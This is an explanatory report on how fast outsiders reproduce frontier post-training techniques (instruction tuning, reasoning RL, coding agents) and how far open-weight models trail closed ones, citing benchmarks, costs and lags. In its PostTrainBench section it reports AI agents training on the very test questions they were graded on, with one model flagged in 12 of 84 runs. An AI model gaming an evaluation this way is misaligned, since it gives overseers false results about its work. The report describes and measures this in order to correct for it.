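# How quickly frontier post-training techniques become cheap to reproduce

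## What is post-training, and what counts as reproducing it cheaply?

Post-training is the part of building a large language model that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. A developer first pre-trains the model on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which only continues whatever text it receives. All later training counts as post-training, including training a model to follow instructions, reason at length before it answers, operate software tools and refuse requests that could cause serious harm.

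New post-training methods have usually appeared first at a few leading laboratories. Other groups then reproduce them, often for far less money. How quickly this happens affects whether laws based on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) still cover the models they were written for. It also affects how long a laboratory can keep a lead in safety training. Any estimate of that speed depends on what counts as a reproduction, and people use the word for different achievements.

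### From base model to assistant

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" as an example. The answer is 77, but a base model may not give any answer, because it continues the pattern of the text. Lambert notes that a base model given a question about the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. It could similarly follow the question about primes with a page of exercises.

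Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this first. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to predict each answer word by word. For the primes question, the example answer lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, adds them up and ends with 77. The training objective is the same as in pre-training, except that it covers only the words of the answer, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions. SFT needs no grader because the model learns to match the example answer, which a person or another model has to write beforehand.

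Preference training starts from two answers to the same question. For example, one might show clear working and reach 77, while the other counts 1 as a prime and reaches 78. A person or another model marks the better answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The probability that answer A beats answer B is usually set at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which depends only on the difference between the scores. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates what people want, so developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model,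 raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a judgement of quality to score answers. The model writes several answers to the primes question, and a short script gives each one a reward of 1 if its final number is 77 and 0 otherwise. Training makes the successful answers more likely, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times over the same questions. The script doesn't check the working, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof. The questions also have to be of the right difficulty, because in the common variants that compare answers within a group, the model learns almost nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. For code, unit tests replace the script. A request to explain opportunity cost has no such check, so it is still handled by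 preference training.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name RLVR and published its whole post-training recipe. Its model with 8 billion parameters scored 76.2 on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, after SFT, 84.3 after DPO and 87.6 after RLVR. Over the same stages, the model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 85.5, so checking only one test can miss a loss on another.

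The table shows the data and compute each stage uses. The data figures are for Tülu 3. The compute figures, which Lambert quotes from the developers' report, are for Olmo 3 Think, a later 32-billion-parameter reasoning model also from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Stage | Data in Tülu 3 | What grades an answer | Compute for Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,344 prompts with example answers | Nothing; the example is the target | Four trial runs of 36 hours, on 256 GPUs each |
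| Preference training (DPO) | 354,192 preference pairs | A person or model that picks the better answer | About 18 hours for a set of trial runs, on 64 GPUs each |
| RLVR | Maths and instruction-following prompts with checkable results | A program | About 5 days, then 21 more days on 224 GPUs for version 3.1 |

These figures cover only the final training runs. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe can take 10 to 100 times as much compute as the final run. Someone copying a published recipe can skip much of that search. Recipes have also become more complex. For several 2026 models, developers first trained a set of specialist models (nine for the Chinese model Kimi K3), then merged them into one by on-policy distillation. In this method, the final model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each word closer to those of the specialists.

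### Method, score and behaviour

An outsider who writes working code for RLVR and runs it on a model has reproduced the method, but that doesn't guarantee a better model. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a small base model, a target test and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and told them to raise the score as far as they could. In a third of its tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the standard order of stages for a reasoning model, SFT and then reinforcement learning against a correctness check. Its models averaged 3.3% on AIME 2025, a set of high-school competition problems, while the official post-trained versions of the same base models averaged 29.2%. The base models scored 5.1% without post-training when the prompt contained a few worked examples.

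The second thing to reproduce is the score on a chosen test, which can be matched without reproducing the third, the model's behaviour across many tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on maths solutions written by a larger Qwen model, keeping only those that ended in the right answer. The model's score on the maths test AIME 2024 rose from 13.0 to 52.0. But its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as writing a set number of paragraphs, fell from 69.2 to 42.3, and its score on a test of conversational question answering fell from 10.0 to 1.7. Judged by AIME alone, the result would count as a cheap reproduction of reasoning training despite these losses.

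The maths problems themselves did not cause the decline. Huan and colleagues trained the same base model on the same problems by reinforcement learning, with only the correct final answers as a signal. That model reached 55.7 on AIME 2024 and kept its instruction following, at 70.0. The fine-tuned model did improve on graduate-level science questions, by 13 points. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) describes another comparison on identical data, in which SFT models lost general abilities in some cases and models trained by reinforcement learning kept them. A broader training set might prevent much of the decline. Lambert and colleagues mixed chat, code, science and safety prompts into their SFT data and adjusted the mixture to protect the other skills.

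Such gaps are likely wherever a single test defines success. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a task specified precisely enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough to train for. Lambert recalls papers from 2023 and 2024 whose small models appeared to beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on automated chat tests. Hardly anyone used those models, because they did not perform as well outside the tests.

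### Open weights, open recipes and budgets

Meta's Llama 3.1 models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their weights, but Meta has not released the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, data, code and training recipe. Tülu 3 is a mixed case because its post-training is fully open but its base model, Llama 3.1, is only open-weight. Olmo 3 is open from pre-training onwards.

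An open-weight release lets anyone with the right hardware download and use a model's finished capabilities. Outsiders still learn little from the weights about how to produce those capabilities themselves. For that they need the post-training recipe, which developers of strong models seldom publish. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers, had publicly available post-training data.

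Budgets differ even more. DeepSeek, a well-funded Chinese laboratory, followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with an open-weight model called R1. The reinforcement learning alone took 147,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek had already used 2.8 million to train the base model. The agents in PostTrainBench had 10 GPU-hours for each model and test, worth about $30 at most. A technique can be reproduced on a budget like DeepSeek's years before it can be reproduced on one like PostTrainBench's, so a statement that it "has been replicated" is ambiguous unless it gives the budget.

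### The quantity to forecast

A forecast needs a target that fixes all of this in advance. A workable one is the first date on which an outsider with budget B, starting from a public base model, recovers a fraction f of the technique's gain on tests the outsider did not tune for. An outsider here is any group without the inventor's unpublished data and code. The fraction is

f = (outsider's score − base score) / (reference score − base score)

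so that 0 means no improvement on the base model and 1 means a full match. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, use the same ratio to sort training runs, keeping those above 0.5. Ideally the reference would be the same base model after the leading laboratory had applied its technique. Laboratories rarely provide that, and researchers fall back on the official post-trained version of the base model. This stand-in captures a developer's whole post-training effort and not a single technique, and for small models it lies well below the frontier.

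A higher f means the same date or a later one. Zheng and colleagues report that on the newest version of PostTrainBench, the base model Qwen3-4B scores 15.49 and its official version scores 61.23. Half the gain (f = 0.5) corresponds to a score of 38.4, and nine tenths (f = 0.9) to 56.7. By November 2026, an agent running on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had reached 39.37, just past the halfway mark. The best agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 53.68, or f = 0.83. So with ten GPU-hours and these tests, the date for f = 0.5 has passed but the date for f = 0.9 has not.

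Results vary widely around the average. Claude Fable 5.1 recovered 44% of the official gain on competition maths and 109% on code, so a forecast depends heavily on which test the forecaster picks.

Progress at a fixed budget has been quick. On the original version of the benchmark, with four base models and seven tests, the best agent in March 2026 scored 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the base models and 51.1 for the official models, so f = 0.36. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, describes a system of several cooperating agents that scored 39.02 within the same ten hours, or f = 0.72. The halfway date therefore falls between March and November. Judging whether a score near the halfway mark had passed it would need repeated runs, since the March leader's score varied between runs by a standard deviation of 1.8 points, or about 0.04 in f.

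A larger B makes the date earlier, but not evenly. Rank and colleagues found average scores of only 10 to 12 with one hour instead of ten, so f is at most 0.1 there. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the limit. In a competition-maths experiment, *TrainExplorer* reports a best score of 13.33% within the first five hours and 33.33% within ten, which are four and ten correct answers out of 30.

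With a far larger budget, a match can come years earlier. In November 2024 the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 averaged 65.1 over twelve tests, against 62.9 for Meta's post-trained version of the same base model. That puts f above 1, but the research institute that built Tülu 3 ran on the order of a thousand or more experiments and drew part of its training data from stronger models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two years later, $30 of GPU time is still not enough for a full match on the averages above, even for smaller models that each have to do well on only one test.

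The last condition in the definition, that the outsider did not tune for the tests, is the hardest to satisfy. Lambert and colleagues checked scores on the twelve tests behind the 65.1 while developing their recipe, but set aside a second group of tests whose scores they did not look at during development. In PostTrainBench, every agent trains towards the test it will be graded on. One agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of function calling (writing correct commands for other software), against 67% for Google's own version, which also had to serve as a general assistant. Some agents even trained on the test questions. Rank and colleagues flagged Claude Opus 4.6, their highest scorer, for this in 12 of 84 runs, and gave flagged runs the base model's score.

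All the values of f from PostTrainBench are therefore on the high side, so the dates they imply are early. A model that recovered 80% of the gain on the test it was trained for might recover much less on tests its trainer never saw, as the drop in instruction following in Huan and colleagues' experiment suggests. *TrainExplorer* lists general-purpose post-training and larger models among the things its method hasn't been tested on.

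## How long did earlier techniques take to be copied?

Three post-training advances are old enough that their copies have known dates, costs and test scores: training models to follow instructions, to reason at length before answering, and to work as agents that use software tools over many steps. Outsiders announced cheap copies of each within about a year, and in one case within two days. Later tests usually showed that the copies matched the originals less closely than their first scores suggested. Instruction following took either three and a half months or two years to copy, depending on which copy one accepts as a successful reproduction.

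### Instruction following

In March 2022, OpenAI published the recipe that most others later followed, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). OpenAI turned GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, into InstructGPT. It hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank answers from the models, and used roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. Training the largest model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (about 5 × 10^21 FLOP), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3.

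Readers of the paper had the method but lacked the human data and a base model that was both strong and small enough to train on a single server. The data problem eased first. In December 2022, *Self-Instruct* described how to make a language model write its own training examples, starting from a small set written by people. Generating the data with GPT-3 cost about $600, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on it through OpenAI's paid service cost another $338. But customers of that service never receive the weights, so the improved model stayed with OpenAI.

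OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Researchers trying to copy it lacked a suitable base model until 24 February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA to researchers in sizes from 7 billion parameters upwards. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) quotes Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford: "As soon as the LLaMA model came out, the race was on."

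Stanford researchers released Alpaca 17 days after Meta released LLaMA. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) prompted text-davinci-003, a successor to InstructGPT, with the 175 human-written examples from the Self-Instruct project to produce 52,000 more, at a cost of under $500 in OpenAI fees. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost under $100. Five of the students then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Alpaca's answer in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89.

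With 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the result is compatible with a modest difference in quality. The comparison also did not test factual accuracy separately. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca made things up more readily than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

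LMSYS, a group of university researchers, published *Vicuna* on 30 March 2023. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing site. Training cost about $300. The researchers had GPT-4 score each model's answers to 80 questions, with up to ten points per answer. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. They advertised "90% ChatGPT quality", with an asterisked note that the evaluation was non-scientific.

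The percentage overstates how much of ChatGPT's performance Vicuna's training reproduced, because plain LLaMA, with no instruction training, already scored 513, or 74% of ChatGPT's total. Vicuna scored 638 and ChatGPT 693, so the training closed about 70% of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. This estimate is rough because GPT-4 scored the models in separate pairings, and LMSYS found GPT-4 a poor judge of maths and code.

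Two months later, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such copies had picked up ChatGPT's abilities or only its style. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations totaling up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words). About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, again without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

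On standard tests the same kind of model did no better than its base model, and sometimes worse. Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, shows the problem most clearly:

| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation of ChatGPT | After imitation on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | | |

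For the 13-billion-parameter model, broad imitation gives f = −0.45, and adding more conversations did not help. But style transferred almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge saw confident, well-organised answers and missed the errors in them.

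Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the test. Training on these closed 64% of the gap for the larger model (last column of the table), so a narrow skill was cheap to copy even in 2023. They concluded that broad ability depended mainly on the base model, but they had tried only SFT, on base models of at most 13 billion parameters. They noted that using ChatGPT's judgements for preference training might work better.

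Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tried something close to this in October, in *Zephyr*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a newer and stronger base model, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then applied DPO to 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models, scored by GPT-4. Neither step used human labels. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 A100s. This excludes the cost of GPT-4's scores, which came from an existing public dataset.

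Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test graded by GPT-4. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, ten times its size and trained with a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-3.5 Turbo was ahead at 7.94, and Zephyr was much weaker in maths and coding. Anthropic's Claude 2 had passed GPT-3.5 on this test by July 2023, scoring 8.06.

It took until November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, for a published recipe, Tülu 3, to broadly match it. The smallest Tülu 3 model averaged 65.1 across twelve tests, just above the 64.7 that Lambert and colleagues measured for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 76.2, ahead of two small commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o mini (69.6) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (75.3). A 405-billion-parameter version, added in January 2025, averaged 80.7, against 81.6 for the full GPT-4o. The gap in open-ended chat was larger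 than these averages suggest, with the largest Tülu 3 model scoring 51.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o scoring 65.0.

Better base models account for part of this progress. Tülu 3 started from Llama 3.1, and Meta's post-trained version of the smallest Llama 3.1 model had already come within about two points of Tülu 3's average. The two-year figure therefore measures how long outsiders needed to match ChatGPT with everything available to them, rather than how long they needed to work out RLHF.

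### Reasoning

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and its accuracy rises the longer it reasons. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning but disclosed little else about its method, and it hid the raw reasoning from users. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) lists early attempts to replicate o1 that relied on tree search (exploring many branching solutions) or on several models working together.

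DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, and described how it had trained the model with RLVR, a simpler approach that worked. Muennighoff and colleagues collected scores for R1, OpenAI's models and several smaller copies on three benchmarks: AIME 2024; MATH500, a set of 500 somewhat easier maths problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Released | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
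|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting point of the two below) | September 2024 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | January 2025 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1 | January 2025 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

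On AIME alone, Alibaba was the first large rival to match o1-preview, with QwQ-32B-Preview, released 11 weeks later. But QwQ was almost 19 points behind o1-preview on science. R1 beat even the full o1 in maths and came within two points of o1-preview in science, so it is a much more convincing match.

DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's post-training at $294,000, assuming GPUs rent for $2 an hour. At the same rate, training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, had cost about $5.6 million. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments. A group that already had a base model of this quality could have run R1's final training for a few hundred thousand dollars, but few groups had one in January 2025.

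On 10 January 2025, ten days before R1's release, a team at Berkeley released Sky-T1, which it said it had trained for under $450. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions, on 17,000 reasoning examples, most of them written by QwQ. Sky-T1 closed 93% of the gap between that model and o1-preview on AIME and 32% on GPQA, but scored slightly below the original model on MATH500.

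Another Berkeley group released TinyZero on 24 January, four days after R1. The group applied R1's reinforcement learning method to a 3-billion-parameter base model, rather than training it to copy answers, and reported a cost of about $30. The main task was a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, and the model learned to try combinations and check them. TinyZero showed that the method works at small scale, but it was not a general reasoning model.

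s1 came out a week after TinyZero, and Muennighoff and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples, then every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the 24,496 left, they drew questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Only about 54% of the chosen answers were correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn how to reason rather than to learn particular solutions.

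Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven GPU-hours, and raised the AIME score from 26.7 to 50.0. Picking 1,000 examples at random instead, or taking the longest, lowered the score by around 30% on average. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. The seven GPU-hours cover only the last step. Someone repeating the project without the published dataset would also pay for 59,000 long answers from Gemini and for the trial runs that showed which ones to keep.

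Muennighoff and colleagues also tried to reproduce the link between longer reasoning and higher accuracy. To shorten s1's reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends it, which forced the model to answer at once. To lengthen it, they suppressed this marker and added the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecked its work. As its reasoning got longer, s1's accuracy rose in a way that resembled o1's. Adding "Wait" raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more correct answers out of 30.

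Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested the two controls separately. When Wu cut the reasoning short, accuracy rose as the limit was loosened in all four models on which a limit could be enforced, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had not had s1's reasoning training. Accuracy rose because a tight limit makes a model answer before it has finished reasoning. Adding "Wait" had no consistent effect. The accuracy of s1 rose at the fourth addition and fell at the fifth, as the model switched between a right and a wrong answer to the same problem. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, accuracy stayed at 77.8% after one addition and after two.

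R1's reasoning grew longer during reinforcement learning, and the model solved problems it could not solve before. A length limit can only reduce the accuracy a model already has. Wu's tests used the same 30 AIME problems, so small differences mean little, but the curve in the untrained Qwen model is hard to attribute to noise. s1 did improve at maths cheaply, since it reached 50.0 without any length control, but its resemblance to o1's scaling came mostly from how Muennighoff and colleagues set up the measurement.

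DeepSeek released R1's weights and named its training algorithm, but did not release its data or many of its settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the attempts to fill these gaps and compares 15 models that other groups trained with R1-style reinforcement learning. All 15 started from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, while R1's base model has 671 billion, so none of them repeated DeepSeek's experiment at its original size.

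Copies that used SFT on R1's answers did well at the larger of the two common sizes, about 32 billion parameters. The two best scored 73.0 and 72.7 on AIME 2024, level with the 72.6 scored by DeepSeek's own model trained the same way. At 7 billion parameters, four copies scored between 20.0 and 36.7, while DeepSeek's version scored 55.5. Zhang and colleagues also report a warning from the developers of one copy, Light-R1, that several of the public training sets contained questions from MATH500. Models trained on those sets may have scores on that test that are too high. DeepSeek's SFT data also included 200,000 examples of writing, role-play and other general tasks, but the copies concentrated on maths and code, so their scores are little guide to general behaviour.

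Most of the small copies were also built on Qwen models, whose training data Alibaba has not published, so it is hard to tell how much of their ability came from the new training. In November 2025, 14 months after o1-preview, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the fully open Olmo 3. Anyone can trace this model's reasoning skills to their source, though it cost much more to train than s1 or Sky-T1.

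### Agents

OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with citations, on 2 February 2025. OpenAI had trained the underlying model for this task with reinforcement learning. Two days after the launch, the company Hugging Face published an open version that answered 55% of the questions on GAIA, a test of research tasks that require tools, compared with 67% for Deep Research. Hugging Face's agent ran on OpenAI's o1, so it copied the software around the model but none of the training.

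An open-weight model trained for the task took longer. In September 2025 Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch, which has 30 billion parameters. It beat OpenAI's agent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions (32.9% against 26.6%), but trailed it on BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure facts (43.4% against 51.5%). A large rival therefore took seven months to partly match OpenAI's agent.

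The usual test for coding agents has been SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from 12 Python projects. An agent receives a report and the project's code, and succeeds if its change makes the relevant tests pass without breaking others. Tim Dettmers, who began working on coding agents at Ai2 in August 2024, says that closed models solved around 30% of the tasks at the time, while an open model with 8 billion parameters solved practically none.

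Much of this gap came from the software around the model, not from training. The small model often misspelled the names of tool functions, so Dettmers wrote software that matched each misspelled name to the nearest real one, which raised the score to 7%. Making sure that every tool command ended properly raised it to 14%, and similar repairs raised it to 24%, compared with 25% for GPT-4o. If Dettmers had compared only the first scores, he would have mistaken faults in the surrounding software for a large lead in post-training.

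To improve further, the model needed examples of an agent at work. The standard way to make them is to insert a bug into a working program, have a strong model (the teacher) fix it, and run the project's unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. Someone has to set up the tests for each project, and many projects have few of them. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, including Dettmers, found a way to make the examples without tests (*SERA*, 2026).

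Their method starts with a random function in a program that works. They tell the teacher that there is a problem of a certain type somewhere downstream of this function, choosing from a list of 51 types. Usually there isn't one. The teacher looks through the code anyway and improves something, perhaps a missing check or an unclear description. It then writes up its change in the form of a problem report. In a second attempt, the teacher receives only the report and the original code, and tries to make the same change again. The overlap between the two changes is

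r = (lines of the first change that also appear in the second) / (lines of the first change)

If the first change has ten lines and the second contains six of them, r = 0.6. Shen and colleagues call an example "soft-verified" if r lies between 0 and 1. The student model then learns by SFT from the full record of the teacher's searches, edits and commands.

Even this light check appeared unnecessary. In datasets of up to 7,400 examples, models trained on examples with high overlap did no better than those trained on unchecked examples. The comparison used few runs (p = 0.066), so checking may still have a modest benefit. Shen and colleagues suggest that a student model still learns from a failed attempt how to navigate a codebase and turn a request into an edit. For their largest datasets, they used examples with no overlap because they had the most of those.

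SERA's data also outperformed data from SWE-smith, a method that inserts bugs and runs tests. With the same teacher, the same base model and 4,776 examples each, training on SERA's data gave a score of 30.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 tasks, compared with 25.3% for SWE-smith's.

The main model, SERA-32B, started from the open-weight Qwen 3-32B and learned from GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model with 357 billion parameters. Its score depends on how much text it can process at once. With 32,000 tokens, it solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 24.4% for Qwen 3-32B and 60.8% for GLM-4.6, so it closed 69% of the gap between them. With 64,000 tokens, it solved 54.2%, while Devstral Small 2, a smaller open-weight model (24 billion parameters) from the French company Mistral, solved 59.1%. The Mistral model solved 68.0% with 256,000 tokens.

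Training on a single project is cheaper. Shen and colleagues spent about $1,300 on 8,000 examples from one codebase at a time, using the smaller GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher. The student solved 52.2% of tasks from the web framework Django and the teacher solved 51.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The student also matched the teacher on a second project, but on a third it solved 37.1% of tasks and the teacher solved 43.5%. A company with a large private codebase might get similar results on its own code, although the experiment used public projects that the underlying models may have seen before.

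Published costs for SERA vary. The Decoder's *Allen AI's SERA brings open coding agents to private repos* gives Ai2's range as $400 to match earlier open-source results and $12,000 to match leading industry models. Shen and colleagues put the cost at $2,000 (40 GPU-days) to beat the earlier open-source results and $9,000 to match Devstral Small 2. The $9,000 figure comes from a curve fitted to smaller runs and applies to 32,000 tokens, where Devstral performs worst. Ai2 (2026) gives a figure of "a few hundred dollars" and says one researcher did most of the work.

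All these prices cover only generating the data and training the final model. According to Dettmers, the team had 32 GPUs and later 96, and tried two other approaches first. Ethan Shen, the intern who did most of the work, started in February 2025, almost a year before the release.

SERA was one of the best fully open recipes for a coding agent when it came out in January 2026, but it was well behind the frontier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified two months earlier, and Dettmers concedes that a model of SERA's size "will not give you frontier performance right now". Closed models had reached SERA's level about a year before its release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in October 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62% in February 2025. This suggests a lag of 11 to 15 months, though the comparison is inexact because each developer used its own software around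 the model.

This comparison has since become less useful. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), whose title raises the question of whether models have learned SWE-bench or memorised it, cites a 2026 post in which OpenAI explains why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding ability. Memorised answers would inflate the closed models' scores and make the gap look too wide. But they could also inflate the scores of Qwen, GLM and their students, so it isn't clear whether the estimated lag is too long or too short.

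### The lags side by side

The table measures each lag from the first release that outsiders could use, except for coding agents, which have no single starting point. For coding agents, it uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the target because Shen and colleagues judge GLM-4.5-Air to be about as good. "Cheap" means under about $10,000 for data and the final training run.

| Technique | First release | First match by a large rival | First cheap match | Cost of the cheap match | What remained unmatched |
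|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | ChatGPT, November 2022 (method published in March) | Claude 2, July 2023, on a chat test: 7 months | Alpaca, March 2023, on short written tasks: 3.5 months | Under $600 | Facts, maths and code; Tülu 3 matched GPT-3.5 on a broad average after 2 years |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | QwQ, on AIME only: 11 weeks; R1, more broadly: 130 days | Sky-T1, nearly, on AIME: 120 days; s1: 141 days | Under $450 for Sky-T1; 7 GPU-hours for s1's final run | Science questions; accuracy that grows with longer reasoning |
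| Web research | Deep Research, February 2025 | Tongyi DeepResearch, on one of two tests: 7 months | None trained; Hugging Face copied the software in 2 days | No training cost | Searching for obscure facts |
| Coding agents | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | GLM-4.5-Air, July 2025: 5 months | SERA, nearly, January 2026: 11 months | $2,000 to $9,000, or $400 to $12,000 by Ai2's public figures | Long tasks; the frontier had moved from 62% to 81% |

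Each of these cheap copies came after a large developer released a model that outsiders could build on or learn from, and it followed that release much sooner than it followed the original technique. Alpaca needed LLaMA and appeared 17 days after it. Sky-T1 and s1 needed a reasoning model whose reasoning they could read, and each appeared about six weeks after the one it learned from. SERA came six months after GLM-4.5-Air, the first teacher that both performed well enough and fitted on the team's GPUs. If Meta had kept LLaMA private, Alpaca's lag of three and a half months would have been longer, even though instruction training would have been no harder.

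Averaging the lags in the table would give a misleading forecast, because the table contains only techniques that someone managed to copy. Suppose laboratories introduce ten techniques, and outsiders copy four of them after 3, 4, 5 and 12 months. The other six are still uncopied after 24 months. The average of the known lags is six months, but the typical technique takes more than 24. Statisticians handle this by recording the uncopied cases as "longer than 24 months", but that requires a list of techniques compiled as they first appear. For post-training, such a list would have gaps from the start, because outsiders can't list a technique that a laboratory never mentions, and groups that fail to copy a technique seldom publish the attempt.

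## How far do open models trail the frontier?

Comparing whole models avoids part of this problem because it needs no list of techniques. Researchers take the best open-weight model, find when a closed model (one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service) first did equally well, and measure the time between the two. Estimates since October 2025 range from three to ten months. Much of the spread comes from which tests researchers choose and how they count the time. A gap between two models also has causes other than post-training.

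### Gaps on combined scores

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, dated 3 December 2026. It compares models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

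Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. It grew to 93 over the next 29 days, though neither model changed. A gap counted this way grows by a day every day and drops when a better open model appears. If developers released an open model every 90 days, each 64 days behind at launch, the gap would average 109 days over time. Raschka's launch figures for earlier models follow no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026.

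Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it estimated that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it found an average gap of four months since January. This is weak evidence that the gap had widened, because the first figure is an average over score levels and the second an average over days, and four months is well within the first estimate's confidence interval.

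The four-month figure also depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the reruns. Requiring a higher score outright would have made the gap six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on the strict rule. But the margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so on the lenient rule it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro and perhaps with later models.

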